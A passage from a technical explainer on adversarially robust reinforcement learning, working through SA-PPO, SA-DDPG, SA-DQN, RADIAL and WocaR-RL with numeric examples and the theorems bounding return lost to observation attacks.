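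The constant 0.4/σ only rescales the penalty, so κ can absorb it. If a two-joint robot's action is (0.3, −0.2) and the bounds are [0.2, 0.6] and [−0.3, −0.1], the largest shifts are 0.3 and 0.1, and the penalty is √(0.3² + 0.1²), or about 0.32. Doubling both shifts would double this penalty but quadruple SA-PPO's. SA-PPO therefore pushes mainly against large shifts and very little against small ones, whereas SA-DDPG's push does not weaken as the shift gets smaller.

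SA-DDPG applies the penalty only to the actor. It draws its training states from a replay memory of up to a million past steps, including steps taken by older versions of the policy and steps with deliberate random noise. It therefore also penalises sensitivity in some states that the current policy rarely visits, while SA-PPO uses only states from its latest round of play.

The actor trains without the penalty for the first million steps. The budget ε then rises to its full value over 500,000 steps and stays there for the last 500,000.

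The weight κ varies greatly between tasks. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 3 on InvertedPendulum and Reacher, and from 30 to 1,000 on Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. They attribute the lower range to the first two tasks having few dimensions. The scale of the rewards probably matters too, because the actor's ordinary loss is measured in units of return and the penalty in units of action. Applying SA-DDPG to a new task will probably require another search for κ.

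### SA-DQN: keeping the top action on top

A DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a perturbation can change all the Q-values without changing the agent's behaviour. The action changes only if another Q-value overtakes the top one. Let *a*\* be the action with the highest Q-value on the true observation. The SA-DQN penalty is

$$R_{\mathrm{DQN}} = \sum_{s}\ \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \max_{y\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,y)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}.$$

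The expression in square brackets is positive if action *y* overtakes *a*\* and negative if *a*\* stays ahead. The constant *c* sets a safety margin. Once *a*\* leads every other action by at least *c* under every allowed perturbation, the penalty stays at −*c* and no longer affects the weights. A loss that is sloped on one side and flat on the other is called a hinge. Zhang and colleagues note that other losses, such as cross-entropy, could replace it.

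Suppose the bounds put Q(*a*\*) in [9, 11] and Q(*y*) in [7, 9.5]. If we compare the two intervals directly, the worst case is 9.5 for *y* and 9 for *a*\*, so the bounded penalty is 0.5. The bounds don't rule out a perturbation that makes the agent choose *y*. With *c* = 1, the penalty can be reduced further until the lower bound for *a*\* is at least 1 above the upper bound for *y*, for example when the two bounds are 9.8 and 8.8.

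Comparing separate intervals can overstate the worst case, so SA-DQN bounds the difference Q($\hat s$, *y*) − Q($\hat s$, *a*\*) as one quantity. In the example, this could give a bound below 0.5. A negative bound would prove that *a*\* still has the highest Q-value.

The tightness of the bounds seems to matter for SA-DQN. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained it with interval bound propagation (IBP) alone, instead of the tighter bounds that Zhang and colleagues used, it still reached the maximum score of 21 in Pong. But in Bank Heist it scored 0 even without an attack, whereas the original version scored about 1,238. They tested only these two games, for lack of time. A plausible cause is that loose intervals overlap even when the network is not very sensitive, so the penalty stays high and outweighs the task objective.

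When SA-DQN uses projected gradient descent (PGD) instead of bounds, the search needs no added noise because the difference between two Q-values, unlike the squared distance in SA-PPO, usually has a nonzero gradient at the true observation.

The rest of the algorithm is ordinary DQN. Training draws batches of 32 past steps from the replay memory and minimises the prediction error plus κ times the penalty, with κ set to 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02. The penalty applies to the network being trained, not to the target network. Zhang and colleagues refreshed the target network every 2,000 steps, except for SA-DQN in Road Runner, where they used 32,000 because their short training run converged better. They showed the agents one frame at a time instead of four and clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1.

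### Biased Q-values

Each output of a DQN network estimates the return after an action and is used to rank that action against the others. The hinge loss is meant to constrain only the ranking, but it also changes the estimates.

Oikarinen and colleagues trace the problem to the fixed margin, which they give as 1. Many actions in a game differ in value by much less than that. For example, an action that only delays the same future rewards by one step has a true Q-value 1% lower when γ = 0.99. If the best action is worth 5, this one is worth 4.95, a gap of 0.05, but the hinge stays active until the network's outputs are at least 1 apart. This would happen even without perturbation (ε = 0). To reduce the penalty, the network has to raise the higher Q-value, lower the other one, or do both, and any of these makes the estimates less accurate.

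An inflated estimate can also spread, because an overestimate in one state raises the training target for the state before it.

Oikarinen and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the network's Q-values with the discounted reward the agent collected over the rest of the episode. In the Freeway episode they plotted, SA-DQN's Q-values were consistently too high, with larger errors than those of their own method, RADIAL-DQN. One episode of one game is weak evidence for the size of the effect, especially when it comes from the developers of a competing method. Their explanation of the bias is more convincing than the measurement because it follows directly from the formula for the penalty.

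The bias does not always matter, because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state leaves the agent's choice unchanged. A more serious risk is that the hinge favours whichever action currently has the highest Q-value, even if the network has ranked it first by mistake. The penalty then increases a bad action's lead over the others, which makes the error harder to correct with the ordinary loss. SA-DQN reduces this risk by training without the penalty at first, since the ranking is usually better by the time the penalty starts.

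### Harmless changes and later consequences

All three penalties depend on how much the agent's output can change, not on how much reward the change would lose. The 0.08 in the one-joint example is the same whether the robot's foot is in the air or about to land. SA-DQN's hinge uses Q-values, but only to determine whether one action can overtake another, and an overlap of 0.5 adds the same penalty whether *y* is nearly as good as *a*\* or disastrous.

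Pong is an extreme case because several of its six actions have the same effect. Two such actions have identical true Q-values, but the hinge still pushes the network's estimates apart until one exceeds the other by the full margin. Oikarinen and colleagues argue that an overlap between two equally good actions is acceptable, so they weight overlaps by the difference in Q-value.

Penalising every change in the agent's action, however harmful, is cautious because it doesn't require an estimate of the harm, and such estimates are poor early in training. If the penalty is small in every state, the agent is safe whether or not its value estimates are right. The drawback is that the network uses capacity, and perhaps gives up some ordinary return, to prevent changes that would have done no damage.

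Each penalty also covers only one time step. For example, perturbations might be able to turn a car's steering by up to 1 degree in each of 100 successive states on a narrow bridge, and by up to 10 degrees in a single state on an open field. If the policy is equally noisy in all these states, SA-PPO's penalty grows with the square of the change, so the total is the same in both places (100 × 1² = 10²). But the small errors on the bridge can add up until the car goes over the edge, while the agent can correct the one large error on the field at the next step.

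The gradient of the penalty has a similar limitation. It makes the agent's action less sensitive to changes in the observation in the states the algorithm has sampled, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid states where a wrong observation is dangerous. In the earlier example of a car with an inaccurate GPS, the penalty encourages similar steering at neighbouring positions, but not a route further from the wall. The advantages and Q-value targets don't encourage such a route either, because the algorithm computes them as if every later observation will be true.

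Finally, the sampled states come from play without an attacker. A successful attack may push the agent into states it rarely or never met in training, such as a robot leaning unusually far. The penalty has had little or no direct effect on the network in those states, so the agent may be most sensitive to perturbations where it most needs to recover.

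## Training on the worst case that the bounds allow: RADIAL and WocaR-RL

SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN penalise a change in the agent's action whether or not it would reduce the reward. RADIAL and WocaR-RL use the same kind of guaranteed bounds but take reward into account. RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, focuses on perturbations that would make good actions less likely or bad ones more likely. WocaR-RL, from 2022, also estimates how much an attacker could reduce the return over the rest of the episode.

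RADIAL trains on a weighted average of two losses:

$$L = \kappa\,L_{\mathrm{nom}} + (1-\kappa)\,L_{\mathrm{adv}} .$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{nom}}$ is the algorithm's ordinary loss. The adversarial loss $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ depends on bounds on the network's output over the perturbation set B(*s*). Setting κ to 1 gives ordinary training, so a larger κ gives less protection, whereas in SA-PPO it gives more. Oikarinen and colleagues used 0.5 for PPO, 0.8 for DQN, and 0.8 or 0.9 for A3C, another algorithm for discrete actions. They computed the bounds with interval bound propagation (IBP) because it is fast, but any differentiable bounding method would work.

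RADIAL uses two adversarial losses. PPO agents train on a guaranteed upper bound on the ordinary loss under perturbation, while DQN and A3C agents train on a penalty for overlap between the output intervals of different actions.

### RADIAL-PPO: worst-case probabilities

PPO's ordinary loss depends on ρ, the new probability of a stored action divided by the old one. If the action's advantage is positive, a lower ρ means a higher loss, so the worst perturbation is the one that makes the action least likely. If the advantage is negative, the worst perturbation makes the action most likely. RADIAL-PPO therefore replaces the new probability with a worst-case one:

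$$\hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t) = \begin{cases} \text{lower bound on } \pi(a_t\mid \hat s) \text{ over } \hat s\in B(s_t), & \hat A_t \ge 0,\\ \text{upper bound on } \pi(a_t\mid \hat s) \text{ over } \hat s\in B(s_t), & \hat A_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

The rest of the clipped objective stays the same. The old probability needs no bounds, because the agent chose the stored actions from true observations.

On robot tasks, these two bounds follow from the bounds on the mean action. Because the policy's spread σ is the same for every observation, the probability density of an action depends only on its distance from the mean:

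$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_i \frac{(a_i-\mu_i(s))^2}{\sigma_i^2}\Big).$$

To find the lowest density, RADIAL-PPO sets each coordinate of the mean to the end of its interval farther from $a_i$. To find the highest, it sets each coordinate to the point in its interval closest to $a_i$, which is $a_i$ itself if the interval contains it.

In the one-joint robot example, the mean torque is 0.2 on the true observation, with bounds of [0.1, 0.4] and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the agent drew a torque of 0.5, the bounds allow a perturbation that moves the mean to 0.1, which would multiply the density of that torque by about 0.87, or to 0.4, which would multiply it by about 1.17. At the first update on new data, the old and new policies are identical, so the ordinary ρ is 1. With an advantage of +1, the ordinary loss is −1 and the adversarial loss is −0.87. With an advantage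 of −1, the ordinary loss is 1 and the adversarial loss is 1.17.

Training can lower the adversarial loss by narrowing the interval around the mean. It can also move the whole interval towards actions that turned out well and away from those that turned out badly. SA-PPO's penalty encourages only the narrowing. The adversarial loss is also proportional to the advantage, so if an action did exactly as well as expected, its advantage is 0 and the loss does not push training to tighten the bounds in that state.

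Using the worst-case probability also changes PPO's clipping, because the limit of a 20% increase for good actions now applies to the lowest probability the bounds allow. If the bounds are wide, raising a good action's probability may still lower the adversarial loss after it has stopped lowering the ordinary loss. The policy can then change more from one batch of data than ordinary PPO would encourage.

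Oikarinen and colleagues also trained PPO agents on ProcGen, a set of video games whose levels a program generates. These agents choose from a finite list of actions. The network gives each action a score, called a logit, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. An action is least likely when its logit is as low as possible and all the others are as high as possible. If two actions have logits of 1.5 and 0.5, the first has a probability of 73%. If each logit can move by up to 0.5 in either direction, that probability lies between 50% and 88%.

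### Stored experience and return under attack

For every stored state and action, no perturbation in the set can raise the current policy's loss above $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$. This does not bound the return. The agent visited those states while acting on true observations, and the advantages estimate how well each action turns out if later observations are also true. An attacker can change which states the agent visits and how well its actions turn out.

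Suppose a robot on a narrow bridge takes a fast step forward, and the step has an advantage of +1 because the robot corrects its balance right afterwards. RADIAL-PPO makes the policy more likely to take that step under any perturbation of the current observation. But if the attacker also perturbs the next observation, the robot may fail to correct its balance and fall. A slower step would have been safer, but the stored advantage does not reflect this. A low adversarial loss therefore means that the policy still favours the actions that worked without an attacker, but it does not provide a lower bound on the agent's reward under attack.

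### RADIAL-DQN: overlapping Q-values

Oikarinen and colleagues also constructed an upper bound on the ordinary loss for DQN. For the chosen action, they took the squared error at whichever end of its Q-value interval was further from the target. For every other action, they added the squared distance from its ordinary Q-value to the further end of its interval. This loss penalises wide intervals even when they are too far apart for a perturbation to change the agent's action. It performed worse than their other design, which penalises only overlap between intervals.

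Let *a* be the action the agent took and *y* any other action. The gap G(*y*) is how much lower the network rates *y* on the true observation, or 0 if it rates *y* at least as high:

$$G(y)=\max\{0,\ Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\},$$

$$L_{\mathrm{adv}}=\sum_{y} G(y)\cdot\max\big\{0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y)-\underline{Q}(s,a)+\tfrac12 G(y)\big\}.$$

The bars mark the upper bound for *y* and the lower bound for *a*. The last term is a safety margin of half the gap.

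Suppose Q(*a*) is 10, with bounds [9, 11], and Q(*y*) is 8, with bounds [7, 9.5]. The gap is 2, so the margin is 1. The upper bound for *y* exceeds the lower bound for *a* by 0.5, and adding the margin gives an overlap of 1.5. The loss for this pair is 2 × 1.5 = 3. It would fall to 0 if, for example, the lower bound for *a* rose to 9.5 and the upper bound for *y* fell to 8.5.

Now suppose *y* is nearly as good as *a*, with a Q-value of 9.9 and bounds [8.9, 10.9]. The overlap is larger, at 1.95, but the gap is only 0.1, so the loss is about 0.2. A perturbation can easily make the agent take *y* instead of *a*, but the agent would lose almost nothing. If the two Q-values are equal, the loss is 0 however much the intervals overlap. In Pong, the network can therefore give the same value to two actions that have the same effect.

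The gradient computation treats the gap as a constant. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by rating every action the same. With the gap held fixed, the network can lower the loss only by raising the lower bound for *a* or reducing the upper bound for *y*.

According to Oikarinen and colleagues, this loss does not bias the Q-values as SA-DQN's does. This is true at ε = 0, where each bound equals the ordinary Q-value and the full gap always exceeds the margin, so the loss is 0. But when intervals overlap, the network can still reduce the loss by raising Q(*a*) or lowering Q(*y*) without narrowing either interval. This pressure is weak but still present for actions with nearly equal Q-values, which SA-DQN's margin biases most.

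The size of the margin matters a lot in some games. Oikarinen and colleagues chose half the gap for simplicity and did not tune it. With no margin, the agents were not robust enough. A margin of three quarters of the gap cut the Road Runner score without attack from about 44,500 to 4,870, and the score was the same at every attack strength they tried. They think the requirement was so strict that the policy collapsed into a simple one with a low reward. A margin of a quarter of the gap also more than halved the Road Runner score, but it barely changed the score without attack in Bank Heist.

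RADIAL-DQN compares separate intervals for *a* and *y*, although bounding the difference directly would be tighter. It avoids some of this looseness by using a duelling network, which computes each Q-value as a value for the state plus a term for the action. The state's value is the same for every action and cannot affect their ranking, so RADIAL bounds only the action terms.

Loose bounds also seem to harm RADIAL-DQN less than SA-DQN, whose score in Bank Heist fell to 0 when it was trained with IBP alone. When Oikarinen and colleagues gave RADIAL-DQN the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds, its scores were similar in three of four games and lower in Road Runner. The weighting may explain this, since an overlap caused by loose bounds adds little to the loss if the two actions have similar values.

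If one of the agent's random training moves is the action with the lowest Q-value, the loss is 0 because every gap is 0. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a symmetric version, suggested by a reviewer, that also penalises overlap with actions rated higher than *a*. In Bank Heist it scored slightly lower without attack and higher against the strongest attack they tried. In Road Runner it scored lower in both cases. They suspect that enforcing more margins makes wrong Q-values harder to correct.

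A more basic weakness is that the gap, like the advantages in RADIAL-PPO, does not account for later perturbations. If two routes have the same Q-value, RADIAL-DQN does not penalize overlap between their intervals, even if one route passes beside a cliff.

### RADIAL-A3C and continuous actions

A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs several copies of an agent in parallel and trains a policy network and a value network on their experience. It has no Q-value for each action, so RADIAL-A3C measures the overlap between logits, with a margin of half the difference between the logits. It weights each overlap by how much more probable *a* is than *y* on the true observation.

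The difference between two actions' probabilities is a poor substitute for the difference between their values. A policy may choose one action 95% of the time even though the alternative is only slightly worse, and the overlap between them then gets a large weight. If the policy gives nearly equal probabilities to a safe action and a disastrous one, as it may early in training, their overlap gets almost no weight.

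The overlap loss does not extend to a robot's torques. A Gaussian policy gives a mean and a spread instead of a separate output for each action, so there are no intervals to compare. Replacing the sum over actions with an integral would not help much, because torques close to *a* always overlap with it and are no worse than it.

### Starting from a trained agent

RADIAL's Atari agents first learn the game without any adversarial loss. Oikarinen and colleagues started with ordinary DQN agents that Zhang and colleagues had trained for 6 million steps and released, then trained them with RADIAL for another 4.5 million. The budget ε rose from 0 to 1/255 over the first 4 million of those steps. On their hardware, the whole process, including ordinary training, took 17 hours, compared with 35 for SA-DQN.

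On MuJoCo, RADIAL-PPO trained for about 1 million steps of ordinary training and 3 million with the adversarial loss. Its IBP bounds cut the computing time to about two thirds of SA-PPO's. But the total of 4 million steps is about twice what Zhang and colleagues used for SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, so longer training may explain part of any difference in return between the published agents.

### WocaR-RL: choosing safer routes

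*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduces its method with an agent that has to walk home past a bomb. One route passes close to the bomb and the other keeps well away. Both lead home when nobody interferes, but on the first route a slight change of direction is enough to reach the bomb. As with the car near the wall, neither the SA penalties nor RADIAL's losses give the agent a reason to take the safer route.

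The paper on WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) considers the range of returns a policy could get under all allowed attacks, the lowest of which is the worst-case return. Smoothness penalties narrow this range, but a narrow range can still be low, as it is for an agent that always presses the same button. Training against a learned attacker raises the worst-case return, but it sometimes lowers the return when there is no attack, and it needs extra play to train the attacker. WocaR-RL aims to narrow the range and raise it without that extra play.

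To do so, it adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}\,L_{\mathrm{wst}} + \kappa_{\mathrm{reg}}\,L_{\mathrm{reg}} .$$

The term $L_{\mathrm{wst}}$ favours actions with a high worst-case value, and $L_{\mathrm{reg}}$ is a smoothness penalty with a different weight for each state. A separate network, the worst-attack critic, learns the worst-case values.

### Learning a worst-case value without an attacker

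Training the critic requires knowing which actions an attacker could cause. Let $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s)$ be the set of actions that the policy takes on at least one observation in B(*s*). This set is hard to compute exactly, but output bounds give a larger set that contains it. For a DQN agent, an action belongs to the larger set if the upper bound on its Q-value is above the lower bound of every other action. With intervals of [9, 11], [7, 9.5] and [3, 5], the larger set contains the first two actions but not the third. For a robot, the larger set is the box formed by the bounds on the mean torques.

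Where ordinary Q-learning uses the best action in the next state, the worst-attack critic uses the worst action in the set:

$$(\underline{T}Q)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and the three actions available in the next state have worst-case values of 10, 6 and −20. The agent takes the first action when it sees the true observation. If the bounds exclude only the third action, the critic's target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. If the bounds also excluded the second, the target would be 10. If they were too loose to exclude any action, it would be −17. Loose bounds can therefore make a safe state appear very bad, and Liang and colleagues name tighter relaxations as one way to improve the method.

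They prove that for a fixed policy, applying this rule repeatedly converges to the true worst-case values if the set is exact. If two tables of Q-values differ by at most *D* in any entry, their minimums over the same set of actions also differ by at most *D*. The rule multiplies that difference by γ, so each application brings the tables closer together, and they converge to the same values from any starting point. With the larger set that the bounds provide, the minimum covers more actions, so the result is never higher than the true worst-case value.

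The rule needs only stored steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state, so no attacker has to play against the agent. RADIAL's greedy worst-case reward (GWC) also uses the lowest-rated action that the bounds cannot exclude, but the agent must play that action in the environment. The rule also works against an attacker who changes the agent's actions directly. It then needs no output bounds, and $A_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the set of actions that the attacker can substitute.

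### Using the worst-case value

In the PPO version, the policy's objective adds $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ times the worst-case value to the advantage of each stored action. During training, this weight rises from 0 to 0.5 on the four-legged robot Ant and from 0 to 0.8 on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. Starting at 0 lets the agent learn to walk before worst-case values begin to influence its choices.

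WocaR-DQN uses three Q-networks, plus the usual target network. One learns ordinary Q-values, another is the worst-attack critic, and the third, the robust network, chooses the actions. To compute the robust network's target, WocaR-DQN takes a weighted average of the ordinary and worst-case values for each next action, discounts the largest average, and adds the reward. Suppose the route past the bomb has an ordinary value of 10 and a worst-case value of −5, while the longer route has values of 8 and 6. With equal weights, the averages are 2.5 and 7, so the robust network favours the longer route.

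The published formula seems to have these weights reversed. As printed in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ multiplies the ordinary value and 1 − $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ the worst-case value. Since $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ is 0 for the first 2 million steps and then rises to 0.5, the robust network would begin by learning from worst-case values alone, whereas in the general loss a $\kappa_{\mathrm{wst}}$ of 0 switches the worst-case term off. Liang and colleagues' earlier workshop version has the same formula. For reimplementing the method, it is safer to check the released code than to copy the formula.

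### Weighting the smoothness penalty by state

WocaR-RL keeps the SA penalty but multiplies it in each state by an importance weight:

$$w(s)=\max_{a}Q(s,a)-\min_{a}Q(s,a).$$

The weight is 0 if the choice of action makes no difference to the return. To test the definition, Liang and colleagues trained a DQN agent on Pong and looked for the states with the highest and lowest weights. The ball was close to the agent's paddle in the highest-weighted state, while the agent's next move barely mattered in the lowest-weighted one.

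RADIAL-DQN compares pairs of actions, whereas this weight applies to the state as a whole. The weight is based on the worst of all actions, so a state may get a high weight because of a disastrous action that no allowed perturbation could make the agent take.

PPO has no network for ordinary Q-values, so WocaR-PPO instead weights each state by its ordinary value minus the lowest worst-case value of any action. If every action in a state has an ordinary value of 10 and a worst-case value of −5, the original weight is 0 because the choice of action makes no difference, but WocaR-PPO's weight is 15. WocaR-PPO therefore emphasises states in which an attacker could greatly reduce the agent's return, whether or not the current action affects the loss.

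Liang and colleagues removed parts of the method to test whether each one helped. On HalfCheetah, WocaR-PPO earned less under attack without the state weights, and adding the weights to SA-PPO improved it. On Hopper, removing the whole smoothness penalty also reduced the return under attack. WocaR-DQN trained in about 18 hours, only one hour longer than RADIAL-DQN.

### Where the lower bound can fail

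Liang and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound on the worst-case value. The theorem supports this when the table of values is exact and the action set contains every action the attacker can cause. The trained agents don't fully meet either condition.

The critic is a neural network trained on steps that the agent took while acting on true observations. An attack may lead to states and actions that are rare or absent in those data, where the critic has to extrapolate. If it overestimates their value, the error carries over into the targets for earlier states.

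On robot tasks, the critic's target also requires the critic's lowest value over a continuous box of torques. WocaR-PPO searches for this minimum with 50 steps of gradient descent, which Liang and colleagues found sufficient in MuJoCo. Any torque the search finds has a value at least as high as the true minimum, so an incomplete search makes the target too high.

It is also unclear how WocaR-PPO computes the box. The pseudocode in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* uses IBP for the bounds on the mean action and a gradient search for the smoothness penalty, and another passage specifies the tighter IBP+Backward bounds. The list of training settings instead gives projected gradient descent (PGD) for the bounds and convex relaxation for the penalty. The list may have swapped the two. If the list is correct, the box contains only the range of actions that the search found. The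 attacker may then be able to cause actions outside the box, so the argument for a lower bound no longer holds.

The same settings give WocaR-PPO an LSTM, a network layer that carries information from one time step to the next, so the agent's action depends on earlier observations as well as the current one. An attacker who has perturbed the earlier observations may be able to cause actions that no perturbation of the current one alone could cause. The definition of $A_{\mathrm{adv}}$ does not cover these actions, because it assumes a policy that depends only on the current observation.

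The critic can still be useful for training if its estimates are higher for safer policies than for more vulnerable ones. On Walker2d and Ant, Liang and colleagues compared these estimates during training with the returns under their strongest trained attacker. The two followed the same trend, but on different scales because the training rewards were normalised. The estimates are therefore better evidence of whether training is making the agent safer than of the return it would earn under the worst attack.

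## What the theorems prove about worst-case return

The training losses limit a perturbation's effect in each state separately, but worst-case return depends on whole episodes. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proved the first theorems connecting the two. They began with an environment small enough to solve by hand.

### Three states and two actions

The environment has three states, S1, S2 and S3. Action 1 keeps the agent where it is, and action 2 moves it from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, or from S3 back to S1. The agent earns 1 for leaving S1 and for staying in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker may show the agent any of the three states in place of the true one.

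The transitions and rewards printed in the paper contradict each other. For example, action 1 leads from S2 to S3 but earns its reward only if the agent ends up in S2. The rules above are a consistent reading and reproduce all the values that Zhang and colleagues report. The last two rows of the table come from solving the same equations for two more policies.

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
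|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum, no attack | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary optimum, worst attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1, worst attack | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2, worst attack | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Coin flip, worst attack | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Action 1 with probability 90%, worst attack | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Action 1 with probability 99%, worst attack | 42.8 | 85.1 | 71.1 |

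The ordinary optimal policy takes action 2 in S1 and action 1 in S2 and S3. The attacker can make it take the wrong action every time by showing S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when the agent is in S2 or S3. The coin-flip policy ignores the observation, so the attacker can't affect it. Exactly one of the two actions earns a reward in each state, so this policy earns half the maximum.

Six of the eight deterministic policies use both actions, and the attacker can reduce the return of each to 0 by showing whichever state triggers the wrong action. The other two always take the same action, and neither earns 50 from S1. This example proves that an SA-MDP, unlike an ordinary MDP, may have no deterministic policy that is at least as good as every random one.

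It also proves that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best in every state. To earn 100 from S2 under attack, the agent must take action 1 whatever it observes, but it then earns nothing from S1. The last two rows show a milder version of this trade-off, where raising the probability of action 1 from 90% to 99% helps in S2 and S3 but hurts in S1.

This result applies only to stationary, memoryless policies, which follow one fixed rule and use only the current observation. Its definition of optimal also requires a single policy to be best from every starting state. If the starting state is known and the numbers of states and actions are finite, a best memoryless policy does exist, because the worst-case return is then a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of policies.

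Memory can also help. An agent that can see its rewards could take action 1 once and keep taking it if that earned a reward. If it earned none, the agent must be in S1, so it could take action 2 once and then action 1 forever. This policy earns 100 from S2 or S3 and 99 from S1, whatever the attacker shows. Zhang and colleagues suggest policies with memory as a topic for further work.

### The attacker's problem for a fixed policy

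Finding the best policy is hard, but finding the worst attack on a given policy means solving an ordinary MDP. The attacker's action is the observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues use this to prove that a worst attacker always exists and can be deterministic. By the standard theory of MDPs, it also needs no memory if the agent's policy is memoryless.

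The worst-case value of each state then follows from repeating one update:

$$\tilde V(s)\ \leftarrow\ \min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_a \pi(a\mid\hat s)\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde V(s')\big].$$

Each repetition multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge from any starting point. With γ = 0.99, reducing an error of 100 to 1 takes about 460 repetitions.

The update has to go through every state and every observation in B(*s*), which is easy with three states but impossible with images. If an attacker can raise or lower each of 28,224 pixels by one brightness step, B(*s*) contains up to 3^28,224 images. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove a bound on the loss for neural agents instead of computing it.

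### A bound on the lost return

Let D(*s*) be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in state *s* and its action probabilities on any observation in B(*s*). Let *D* be the maximum of D(*s*) over all states, and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest absolute reward for one step. With its constant corrected, the bound is

$$V_\pi(s)-\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D .$$

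Comparing two copies of the agent, one that sees true states and one that sees perturbed states, shows why 1 − γ appears twice. The copies share their random numbers so that they choose the same action as often as possible. At each step, they choose different actions with probability at most *D*. Until their actions first differ, both are in the same state and have earned the same rewards. After that, the copy that sees perturbed states can lose at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ relative to the other, which is the difference between earning the highest and the lowest reward forever. A loss that begins at step *t* is discounted by $\gamma^t$, and adding $D\gamma^t$ over all steps gives $D/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying this sum by the maximum loss gives the bound.

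Zhang and colleagues derived their version from a theorem in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which compares the returns of any two policies. Here the two are the agent's own policy π and the policy π′ that results when an attacker chooses its observations. In slightly simplified form, the theorem gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi')\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\pi'(a\mid s)\big)\,r(s,a)\Big]+\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_s[D(s)].$$

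*J* is the expected discounted return, and *r*(*s*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward. The averages are over the states that the unattacked agent visits, with later visits discounted. The first term covers the change in immediate rewards, and the second covers the change in which states the agent reaches.

The absolute differences in action probabilities add up to at most 2D(*s*), so the first term is at most $2R_{\max}D/(1-\gamma)$. Adding the two terms gives

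$$2R_{\max}\Big[\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]D=\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D .$$

The 2020 paper omits the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the first term, so the bracketed part of its constant is $1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found and corrected the error in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000.

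The correction is only 1%, but the original inequality can fail. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until it takes a wrong action, and −1 per step from that step on. Without an attack, its return is 100. If an attacker can cause the wrong action with probability 0.00001 at each step, the return falls by 0.1998. The original constant limits the loss to 0.1980, and the corrected one limits it to 0.2000. The example also shows that no constant smaller than the corrected one would hold for every environment.

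### How small the distance must be

With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every return lies between −100 and 100, so an attack can't lower the return by more than 200. The bound on this drop is 20,000 × *D*, which is below 200 only if *D* is below 0.01.

In the earlier SA-PPO example of a robot with one joint, the KL divergence implied, by Pinsker's inequality, a total variation distance of at most 0.2. If 0.2 were the largest distance in any state, the bound on the loss would be 4,000, which is 20 times the largest possible loss. The exact distance of about 0.16 would still give a bound of about 3,200. Proving that an attacker can lower a return of 100 by at most 10 would require a *D* of at most 0.0005, which corresponds to a torque shift of about 0.0006.

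The theorem therefore gives a reason to reduce the distance, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the worst-case return of a trained agent whose actions can still shift noticeably. It also bounds only the loss, which is 0 for the coin-flip policy even though that policy earns half of what an unattacked agent can.

The 2020 bound uses the maximum distance over all states, including states the agent never visits, whereas SA-PPO's penalty sums the divergences over sampled states. Andam and colleagues replace the maximum with the discounted average of D(*s*) over the states that the unattacked agent visits. The average is enough because both copies in the two-copy argument follow the unattacked agent's path until they first choose different actions, and after that the bound already assumes the largest possible loss.

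Whether the bound uses the maximum or the average of D(*s*) matters most for agents with deterministic policies. For a DQN agent, D(*s*) is 1 if some perturbation can change the action and 0 if none can, so a single vulnerable state makes the bound based on the maximum useless. The average is the discounted share of steps at which an attacker could change the action. If that share is 0.5%, the loss is at most 100, which is still half the possible range.

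The 2020 paper also defines total variation distance in two ways, with a factor of one half in the return bound and without it in the SA-DDPG analysis. Using a distance from the SA-DDPG analysis in the return bound therefore doubles the result, which is still a valid but looser bound.

### Bounds with the RADIAL and WocaR-RL terms

The theorem from *Constrained Policy Optimization* contains a function of the state that the user can choose freely. Setting it to 0 gives the bound above. Andam and colleagues obtain a second bound by choosing the agent's ordinary value function:

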